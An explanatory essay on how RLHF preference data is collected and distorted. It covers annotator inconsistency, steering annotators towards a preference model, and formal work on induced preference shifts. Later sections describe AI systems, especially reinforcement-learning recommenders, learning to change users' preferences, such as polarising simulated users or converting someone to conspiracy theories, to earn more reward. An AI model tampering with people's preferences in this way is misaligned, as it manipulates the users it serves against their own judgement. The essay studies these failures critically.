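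Before training on rankings, Bansal and colleagues dropped every comparison their AI annotator called a tie, 47% of the total. Christiano and colleagues also left out answers that expressed no preference. If a developer doesn't allow ties, people without a preference have to pick an answer anyway, and their picks go into the data with everyone else's.

It helps to ask annotators how strong their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same reply 68% of the time. Where they had first called a reply slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested their models only on comparisons rated "much better". This makes the test cleaner but excludes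 close judgements, where people are most likely to construct a preference.

Annotators can also read the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. The first might always pick the long reply about the job and the second the warm one. Each would pass a consistency test, even though they were applying different standards.

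Asking people about their general priorities produces another kind of data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which about 1,400 people said which qualities they wanted in an AI's replies and then scored replies from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants thought were strong on it. But features the survey didn't mention, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as closely related to the scores as text-based measures of the qualities it did mention. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their scores, and their stated priorities didn't predict this.

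*PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 of these people, showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and let them revise it. They changed only 57 characters on average. Their views may have been stable, but showing people their old answers also makes those answers the default, which they may keep for that reason alone.

The order of the replies is easier to deal with. Bansal and colleagues gave the AI annotator each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer flipped. With people this doubles the work, so a developer might randomise the order instead. The choices of annotators who always pick the first reply are then split evenly between the two replies, which pulls the result towards a tie, as an even mix of wordings did in the disease problem. The reward model will tend to favour the right reply but underestimate how strongly people prefer it.

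According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the replies and a label for the winner. A developer who inherits such a dataset can see which reply the rater chose but little of what influenced the choice, like the observer who saw a shopper's purchases but not the advertisements.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before training on it. They distinguish four types of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference depends on which considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact results from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it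 may not be fully settled.

They propose telling these apart by asking for the same judgement more than once. An annotator could see the same item on another day, in different words or in a different order, or judge several items that involve the same value. Her consistency is the share of repeated items on which her two answers agree:

Consistency = (1/N) × number of items where |first score − second score| ≤ 15

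Here N is the number of repeated items, scores run from 0 to 100, and the tolerance is 15 points. Failing the test after time passes suggests a non-attitude, while failing it after the wording changes suggests a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues ran the time and wording tests on existing data, but not the order test.

For the test over time, they searched PRISM for annotators who had given exactly the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They found 44 cases and sorted them by hand.

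| Type | Example | Scores | Share of the 44 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Cookbook advice for someone who asked for a story about food | 100, 50 | 32% | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
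| Genuine but unsettled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | 2% | Train on it |

The shares cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The sorting also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, which largely explains why all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. But PRISM's annotators scored up to four replies to the same prompt, so "Hi there!" may have looked better or worse depending on the replies beside it. That would make the inconsistency a context effect like the one with the elegant pen, and it would mean that the annotator did have a preference.

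The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's "boron control systems" and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its "boron levels".

Ghafouri and colleagues treat all these large differences as signs of constructed preferences, but some may come from careless answers. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the first wording made the request seem more harmful overall. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app produced nearly as many large differences, but averaged 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences ran in both directions and cancelled out, as they would if people were answering carelessly. Only the choice of reactor wording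 would let a developer push the result in a chosen direction.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave mean harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. They report this gap as the effect of filtering out highly inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much. They also report that filtering flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To count the flips, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how they got 18.6% from these counts.

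A bigger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. This analysis doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. It looks at how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on one theme:

Inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of prompts she rated

Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about privacy at around 60, while another gives 20 to a question about how a school records grades and 60 to one about which personal details it keeps on pupils. The second annotator looks less consistent by this measure. Yet in their test of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues judged the question about personal details to be more harmful, and counted annotators as consistent only if they rated it more than 15 points higher than the question about grades. The filter can therefore remove people for distinguishing between prompts that they should rate differently.

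Filtering out inconsistent annotators also selects among people by their views. The less consistent annotators were markedly more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Age, sex, income and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent. A developer could therefore filter the annotators, confirm that the remaining group was still balanced on these traits, and not notice that it had become stricter. A developer who wanted a stricter model could get one by requiring more consistency.

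The consistent annotators may have thought harder about harm, in which case the filter improves the data. But this needs checking, because people who are consistent from the start can have different preferences from those who become consistent later, as in Goldin and Reck's data-sharing example. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

Repeating exactly the same items would avoid the problem with themes, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. However, someone who sees the same wording twice may construct the same preference twice and appear to have a settled view. To check whether the view is settled, the developer has to vary the wording as well.

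### Teaching annotators to fit the formula

A developer can change how people answer instead of removing those whose answers don't fit. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. People chose between two short clips of the game, and the researchers tried to make their choices follow one of two rules.

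Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination, which is worth 50 points. Each move costs 1 point, and a coin is worth 1. In the first clip, the van makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. In the second, it picks up a coin during its three moves and scores −2, but ends up six moves away. The rule called partial return, which Christiano and colleagues assumed, adds up the points within each clip, so it favours the second. The rule called regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play:

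Best total from the start: 50 − 5 = 45

First clip: −3 + (50 − 2) = 45, so regret is 0

Second clip: −2 + (50 − 6) = 42, so regret is 3

Regret therefore favours the first clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret, which a real developer wouldn't know, without telling them to use it. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, correcting their practice answers. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

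| Intervention | Rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

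When the researchers didn't try to influence people, their choices fitted regret better than partial return, which left more room to move them towards partial return. Replacing "do you prefer" with four other words moved them ten points. The effect of a question is hard to predict, though. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

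The groups were small, with about 40 people each when the researchers displayed the quantities and nine or ten in the other experiments. They were also selected, because the researchers used comprehension and attention checks to discard the answers of 19 out of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 out of 60 in the first experiment on wording.

### Whether the underlying reward stays fixed

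Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend the method by saying that it changes how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. This is a fair description in their game, where they taught everyone what moves and coins were worth before asking for any choices. After the training in partial return, they asked, "which path has the highest score so far?" That question has a right answer, and someone who gives it misrepresents nothing, provided the algorithm treats her answer as a report of the score, not of the path she would choose.

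After training people to judge paths by either regret or partial return, the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path favoured by their rule was better, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. The partial return group had followed their rule in three quarters of their choices, so the data make them appear to share a way of judging that they only partly agreed with.

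A closer fit didn't always help the algorithm either. The reward functions it learned from people trained in partial return often led to poor driving. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of clips in which one van finishes early, and the results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind. They could detect the failure because they knew the true rewards.

An annotator may have to choose between a warm reply about moving to another city and one that lists the costs, though nobody has taught her how to weigh warmth against detail. If the developer asks which reply has better immediate outcomes, she may think of how the reader will feel and pick the warm one. If the developer asks which reflects better decision-making, she may pick the list of costs. If she already has a settled view, one of these questions may measure it badly. If she forms her view while answering,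 there is no underlying preference for the developer to preserve, and the choice of question determines what the model learns. A close fit between the model and her answers can't show which question was right, because training can produce a close fit with either.

Even in the game, training may have given people answers they would not otherwise have had. Untrained people said "can't tell" for 27 of their 500 pairs, while people trained in partial return did so for only 3. The researchers left these responses out of the data, so the reward model learned from the trained group's extra answers but not from the untrained group's uncertainty.

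Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different rules, because each contains information the other lacks. Labels based on partial return record that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret record that buying the ticket was a mistake. A second dataset would also help when preferences are constructed. If the warm reply won under one question and the list of costs won under the other, the developer would at least know that the wording had decided the result.

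## Which version of a changing person the system should serve

Besides rigging its conclusion about what a person wants, a learner can change what she wants, which is called an induced preference shift. After a year of her assistant's questions about career gains, the woman with the job offer may want things in December that she would have rejected in January. Carroll and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically to find out which of a person's successive preferences current training methods serve, and whether any rule for choosing among them works well.

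Their model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to describe a problem in reinforcement learning. In an MDP, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function scores the step. A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and an action can change θ as well as the world. The model therefore needs the probability of each combined result:

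T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. In January, the woman can have a view on what her assistant should do in December, even if she will disagree with that view by then.

A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it earns the most total reward when that state's reward function, R_θ, scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. Somebody then has to decide which state's reward function to use.

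### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system does nothing. He scores each step as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

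The original Bob never wants to be shown this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both standards, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob's current cognitive state scores each step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they count clicks. The first exposure then costs 100, because the original Bob scores it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, the totals are:

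Always show: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Never show: 10H

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Over ten, the scores are 800 and 100. If the original Bob's preferences determined the score for all ten steps, converting him would score −1,000.

Nothing in the model guarantees that a point means the same to both Bobs, so a defender of real-time reward can't conclude from these numbers alone that Bob is better off converted. Real-time reward would also give each Bob a reason to exaggerate his scores. To stop a system that plans ten steps ahead from converting him, the original Bob would have to score the first exposure below −800. If the converted Bob then raised his own score from 100 to 200, the original would have to go below −1,700, and the exaggeration could continue without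 end.

A system that maximizes real-time reward can act against a person's preference even when she holds that preference in every state. Suppose she normally gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but once influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. In both states she prefers to be left alone, but over ten steps the system earns 50 points by leaving her alone and 185 by influencing her nine times and then stopping. It earns more only because she scores both options higher once it has influenced her.

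### Long horizons and short ones

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, the course that her cognitive states would have taken if the system had always done nothing. A policy π influences her if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person in this sense. This definition covers both good and bad influence, including preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. It also covers side effects, so a system rewarded only for acting at random would have an incentive for influence if random actions happened to change people.

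Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates such an incentive whenever the horizon (the number of steps over which the system maximises reward) is long enough and influence raises the long-run average. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states, no randomness and two cognitive states, where only the system's action can move the person from the first to the second and she can never go back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited time. If, for some positive ε,

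r̄(after influence) − best r̄(without influence) > ε

then every optimal policy influences her once the horizon is long enough. Bob can recover, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic works in the same way. The system pays the cost of influence once and collects the benefit at every later step. A change that costs 1,000 points and then adds one point per step pays for itself after about 1,000 steps. In this model, no finite objection at the start can protect a person from a system that plans far enough ahead.

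Keeping horizons short isn't enough, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets more engagement than news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so she engages less later. A system that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while one that looks further ahead serves news until the last step, when there is no later engagement to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon might also let a system learn to make people addicted, which it couldn't learn with a one-step horizon.

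Influencing a person is sometimes optimal only at intermediate planning horizons. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence her.

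Developers can also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video based on a prediction of how long the user's whole session would last. The system made one choice at a time, but its prediction included the effects of that choice on later choices. If a company keeps deploying such a system and retraining its predictions on the results, the process approaches reinforcement learning over the whole session, at least when the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable.

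### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Another way to remove the incentive might be to record what people want before the system starts and score everything by that record. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward. A developer could end up using it by fitting a reward model to a user's current preferences and then training the system against that model over long simulated conversations.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. This is called lock-in. Refitting the reward model every few months may not help, because each time Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm by encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that a patient endorsed in his first session but would otherwise have come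 to question.

Lock-in can also mean keeping people away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person play Overcooked, a cooking game where players put onions in pots and use plates to deliver the soup. The more often she does a task, the more she enjoys it. If she starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, because she might come to enjoy it. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to make her love onions. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves onions is easier to please, and the robot could block the plates until her preference changes.

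*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a broader case against fixed values. It argues that AI systems change what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, so values recorded before deployment won't fit the world afterward. It also argues that retraining can't solve this, because people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. The claim about retraining seems too strong, since the people who supply new data may have learned new concepts along with everyone else. Bob's case is harder to fix with new data, because the system has changed the person who supplies it.

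Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. A system that maximises initial reward makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to write, although each step is worth −10 by his new preferences. Fulfilling his ambition destroys it rather than locking it in, so the system ends up serving a preference he no longer has.

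A system can also serve someone badly by ignoring changes it didn't cause. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that when preferences can switch, a system that never uses feedback on its actions accumulates losses in proportion to time. In the simplest case, a person switches from one option to another at a random moment. Over 100 rounds, a system that sticks to her original preference will be wrong about 50 times on average, while one that updates after its first mistake will be wrong about once. But the proof assumes that she would have switched whatever the system did. If the system caused the switch, updating quickly means accepting the result of its own influence.

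### Eight answers to the question of whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do over at least three steps to Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories, and whether it would push Derek into poetry.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes | No | Favours turning people into ones who give higher scores |
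| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Locks in old preferences, or serves them after they have gone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step under inaction | No | Yes | Gives up on helping her to improve on that course, and can still influence her |
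| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she changes | No | No | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Allows clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of her, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
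| Unanimous improvement | Every version she could become, compared with inaction | No | No | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Under final reward, the system can choose which preferences a person will have when they look back, although judging at the end sounds sensible because people often understand an experience better afterwards. In Derek's case, the best policy pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the poetry. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, since annotators judge a reply only after reading it, by which time it may have changed their minds. If a whole reply counts as one step, however, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. These comparisons are loose because they depend on assumptions about when people give feedback and how much the system can infer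 about them.

Natural shifts reward avoids locking Bob in because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. The idea comes partly from earlier work on recommender systems. It fails with Derek because he would go on wanting to be a poet if the system did nothing, so by that standard the system should make him a poet.

The version of a person that the system puts first doesn't have to be one she could become. Philosophers have proposed using the judgements of a calm, fully informed ideal observer, which is close to the standard that Sunstein and Thaler use for nudges. Even when the version is well chosen, serving it can lead the system to influence the person. If somebody decides that the ambitious Derek is the real one, the system will turn him into the unhappy poet.

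Carroll and colleagues propose unanimous improvement themselves, under the name ParetoUD. It requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction by the standard of every cognitive state the person could reach:

Total R_θ under the policy ≥ total R_θ under inaction, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that could be made better by one standard without becoming worse by another. Bernheim and Rangel were similarly cautious in keeping only the rankings that hold under every frame, but here the standards belong to different versions of a person. The rule also leaves similar gaps. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would be content with either once it happened. Staying stuck is the worst outcome by every standard, so the system may push Taylor towards either career. An assistant that earns a commission from a cookery school could send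 every such person there without breaking the rule.

Many developers avoid the question by assuming that preferences don't change. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a method for fitting reward models to individual users, lists this assumption among its limitations and notes that existing benchmarks mostly record what users want at a single point in time. A system built on this assumption can still favor a person's earlier or later preferences, depending on when the feedback was collected and from whom.

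### The same numbers with a different verdict

Most people would probably say the system should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised, or do nothing. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

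Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the effects of each action. A rule based only on the mathematics must therefore either convert Bob and nudge Diana, or do neither. Someone who wants to protect Bob but help Diana needs a reason that isn't in the numbers. It also isn't entirely clear that the system should nudge Diana, since she may have a right to be left on the couch.

One reply is that the numbers are incomplete and better ones would show why the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that developers could elicit everything that matters. The reward functions in their own model score the system's actions but not changes in a person's cognitive state, so Bob can't directly express an objection to having his mind changed. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents did object to AI that actively advances a position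 and tries to influence users, because they wanted to make their own decisions or wanted the AI to be impartial.

Another approach is to look at how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from deliberation, and that developers need to understand what caused a change before deciding how to treat it. It may make sense to weight people's answers differently if they have thought more carefully, but a method that tolerates noise is better if their answers merely fluctuate. A list of answers usually won't show which of these happened.

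Kanwal and Tran record people's beliefs separately from their preferences, and propose that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what people want. This would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and a workout needn't give Diana any. It wouldn't settle what to do about the woman with the job offer, because a year of questions about her career might lead her to value her career more without believing anything false.

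### What it means to do nothing

The inaction baseline is hardest to define for systems that can't avoid acting, such as a recommender, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably serve news, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. An assistant that has to find out what someone wants has a similar problem. If it stays silent, it isn't doing its job, and any question it asks will be framed in some way.

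The choice of baseline can determine whether the assistant had any worrying influence. Suppose the woman rates the importance of her career at 50 out of 100 in January and 70 in December. She would have reached 55 with no help and 68 with a human careers adviser. The assistant therefore raised her rating by 15 points compared with no help, but by only 2 compared with the adviser.

Her ratings also depend on how someone asks for them. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her in her current cognitive state. If the questions are about losses in January and gains in December, that method may infer two different reward functions even if she hasn't changed. Measuring an induced preference shift therefore requires asking the same questions both times, preferably under several frames.

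Kanwal and Tran try to deal with this by giving the presentation of a choice its own variable. In their model, x is the state of the world, b is the person's beliefs and m is the way the system presents information, frames options and asks for answers. The next step depends on all of these:

P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

Designers and institutions set m, and the system's training determines a, so one can ask how much of a change came from the interface and how much from the system's optimisation. This distinction works less well for an assistant that writes its own questions, because its choice of frame is then one of its actions.

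They also think that unanimous improvement is too cautious, on the grounds that inaction always satisfies it. That isn't quite right, since inaction fails in Taylor's case, but they are right about people like Bob, whose two standards conflict sharply. Instead of forbidding influence that some version of a person would reject, they would limit its amount. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a chosen baseline. The limits are

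Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget and δ is the most that her preferences may differ from the baseline at any one time. The baseline needn't be inaction. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor.

The budget counts a shift again for every period it lasts. If the budget is counted weekly, moving the woman by 2 points for a year uses 104 points, slightly more than the 100 used by moving her 20 points for five weeks. Only δ would treat the larger shift as worse. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss influence completely. An assistant equally likely to push her 20 points towards her career or 20 points away from it would leave the expected value unchanged and use none of the budget.

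Kanwal and Tran add a test of whether the person endorses what happened to her, but the test comes at the end, so Bob could pass it once he had been converted. They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They also concede that comparing people with what they would have become without the system is a poor standard when their existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. An assistant under a tight limit could do little to help a gambler quit. A limit loose enough to allow that would also let the assistant turn someone else into a gambler, unless the designers decide in advance which of those changes is an improvement.

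## Recommender systems that shift tastes

Bob is hypothetical, but systems that might convert someone like him already exist. Billions of people use social media, where recommender systems choose most of what they see without asking what they want. Suppose a system shows a woman some items and she clicks on one. What she sees may change her tastes slightly, and engineers then retrain the system on her clicks. If she clicks on more football this month, the retrained system will show her more football, whether she has always liked it or picked up the taste from last month's feed.

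This loop can change people's tastes even if nothing rewards the change. Training for long-run engagement rewards it if the new tastes produce more clicks than the old ones, as in Bob's case. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons new tastes might produce more clicks. A site may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a person with strong preferences may click more than a fairly neutral one.

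### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to change people's tastes to get more clicks. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and let a recommender show each one 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing post shown to this user raised the chance of a click on later left-wing posts, up to 75%.

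Showing her 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. But suppose that eight right-wing posts were enough to bring her to the limit. The recommender could then expect

8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

Polarising her first would pay as long as it took no more than 16 posts.

The recommender used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action eventually brings. Without being given any information about polarisation, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session working out which side a user was on, the second quarter mostly showing posts from the opposite side, and the second half mostly showing posts from the user's own side. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because it couldn't change that user's tastes. It also used the strategy on users who weren't part of its training.

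The strategy works only because Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarise people, a rule they greatly simplified from research into social media users. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that field experiments on feeds, including ones that showed people more from the other side, have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

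Tampering also gained the recommender very few extra clicks. A crude alternative got a similar number by picking sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the recommender learned to tamper every time they retrained it, even though a safer policy got about as many clicks. A company in this simulated world could therefore have avoided deliberate tampering without losing many clicks.

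They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. A system could learn to tamper if it can change people's preferences and would get more reward by doing so. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it would recommend something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

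Making the learning process uninfluenceable wouldn't stop a recommender from shifting users' tastes. Its reward function is a fixed count of clicks, so it has no conclusion about its goal to rig, and it changes the person who clicks instead. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that counterfactual remedies for reward tampering don't carry over, because they don't let a person's real preferences affect what the system observes next. A recommender has to observe those effects, as clicks, to learn anything. Another remedy would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes, but this is a form of initial reward and can lock those tastes in.

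### Estimating a shift before deployment

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to work out, before a recommender reached any users, which changes in their preferences it would cause and which would happen anyway. They started with records of what existing recommenders showed people and what people chose. They trained a neural network to estimate a person's current preferences and predict her next choice from them. To see how a new recommender would change her preferences, they let it pick a list of items, simulated her choice, added that choice to her history and repeated the process.

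They then compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the course her preferences would take if a recommender showed her random items, which they call natural preference shifts. Let x_t be the item she picks at step t, u_t her preferences at that step, and s_t her preferences under the safe shift. The product u_t · x_t measures how well the item suits her. The distance from the safe shift is the expected value of

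Σ (u_t · x_t − s_t · x_t)

This is how much better the items suit her than they would have suited the person she would otherwise have been.

To test the method, they simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, with neighbouring directions representing similar tastes. They trained a myopic recommender to maximise immediate engagement, a second to maximise long-run engagement by reinforcement learning, and a third to maximise the sum of the three scores in the table. The sum penalises departures from safe shifts.

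| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner drove users towards one part of the circle, where what it showed them suited them well but would have been worthless to them at the start. Its sum is 35% lower than the myopic recommender's, which is 40% lower than the penalised recommender's. The penalised recommender's lead over the myopic one is partly built in, because Carroll and colleagues trained it on the same sum that they used to judge it. By users' current preferences, it scores 30% below the unpenalised reinforcement learner. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss of engagement as slight, but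 a company that already optimises long-run engagement would notice it.

Calculating these scores also requires the users' true preferences, which a real company doesn't know. When Carroll and colleagues used their neural network both to train the recommenders and to evaluate them, the penalised one still scored higher. But the network overestimated the unpenalised one's sum, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

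The simulation rests on strong assumptions. The simulated users choose items by much the same formula that RLHF assumes for annotators, and the method must be given a formula of this kind. Their tastes change because they partly choose their own preferences, leaning towards "convenient" ones that they expect the recommender to satisfy. This idea comes from the economist Douglas Bernheim and others. Carroll and colleagues also made users more predictable in two parts of the circle, which gave recommenders an incentive to move them there. They say they designed the test so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this.

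Real users can also leave the platform. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models how recommendations shift users' opinions, and shows that a user who gradually gives up the platform drifts back to her original opinion. A recommender that optimizes for the long run would have to weigh the gain from changing users against the risk of losing them.

A random recommender isn't neutral either. If nine in ten videos on a site are about football, a random selection will mostly show football, and the method will count any resulting taste for football as natural.

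### When a prediction changes the rating

Some recommenders display a prediction of the rating a person will give. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, found that people's own ratings move towards the prediction they see. In one experiment, viewers watched the same sitcom episode and rated it out of 5. Beforehand, some saw a predicted rating of 4.5 and others saw 1.5, both made up by the researchers. The first group gave the episode 3.48 on average, and the second gave it 2.78. When the researchers described the system as in early development, the gap shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

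The effect was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode, too late for it to change how much they had enjoyed watching. They seem to have constructed the rating while answering, using the prediction as an anchor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a recommender can influence the answers it collects, but not that it can change tastes for long.

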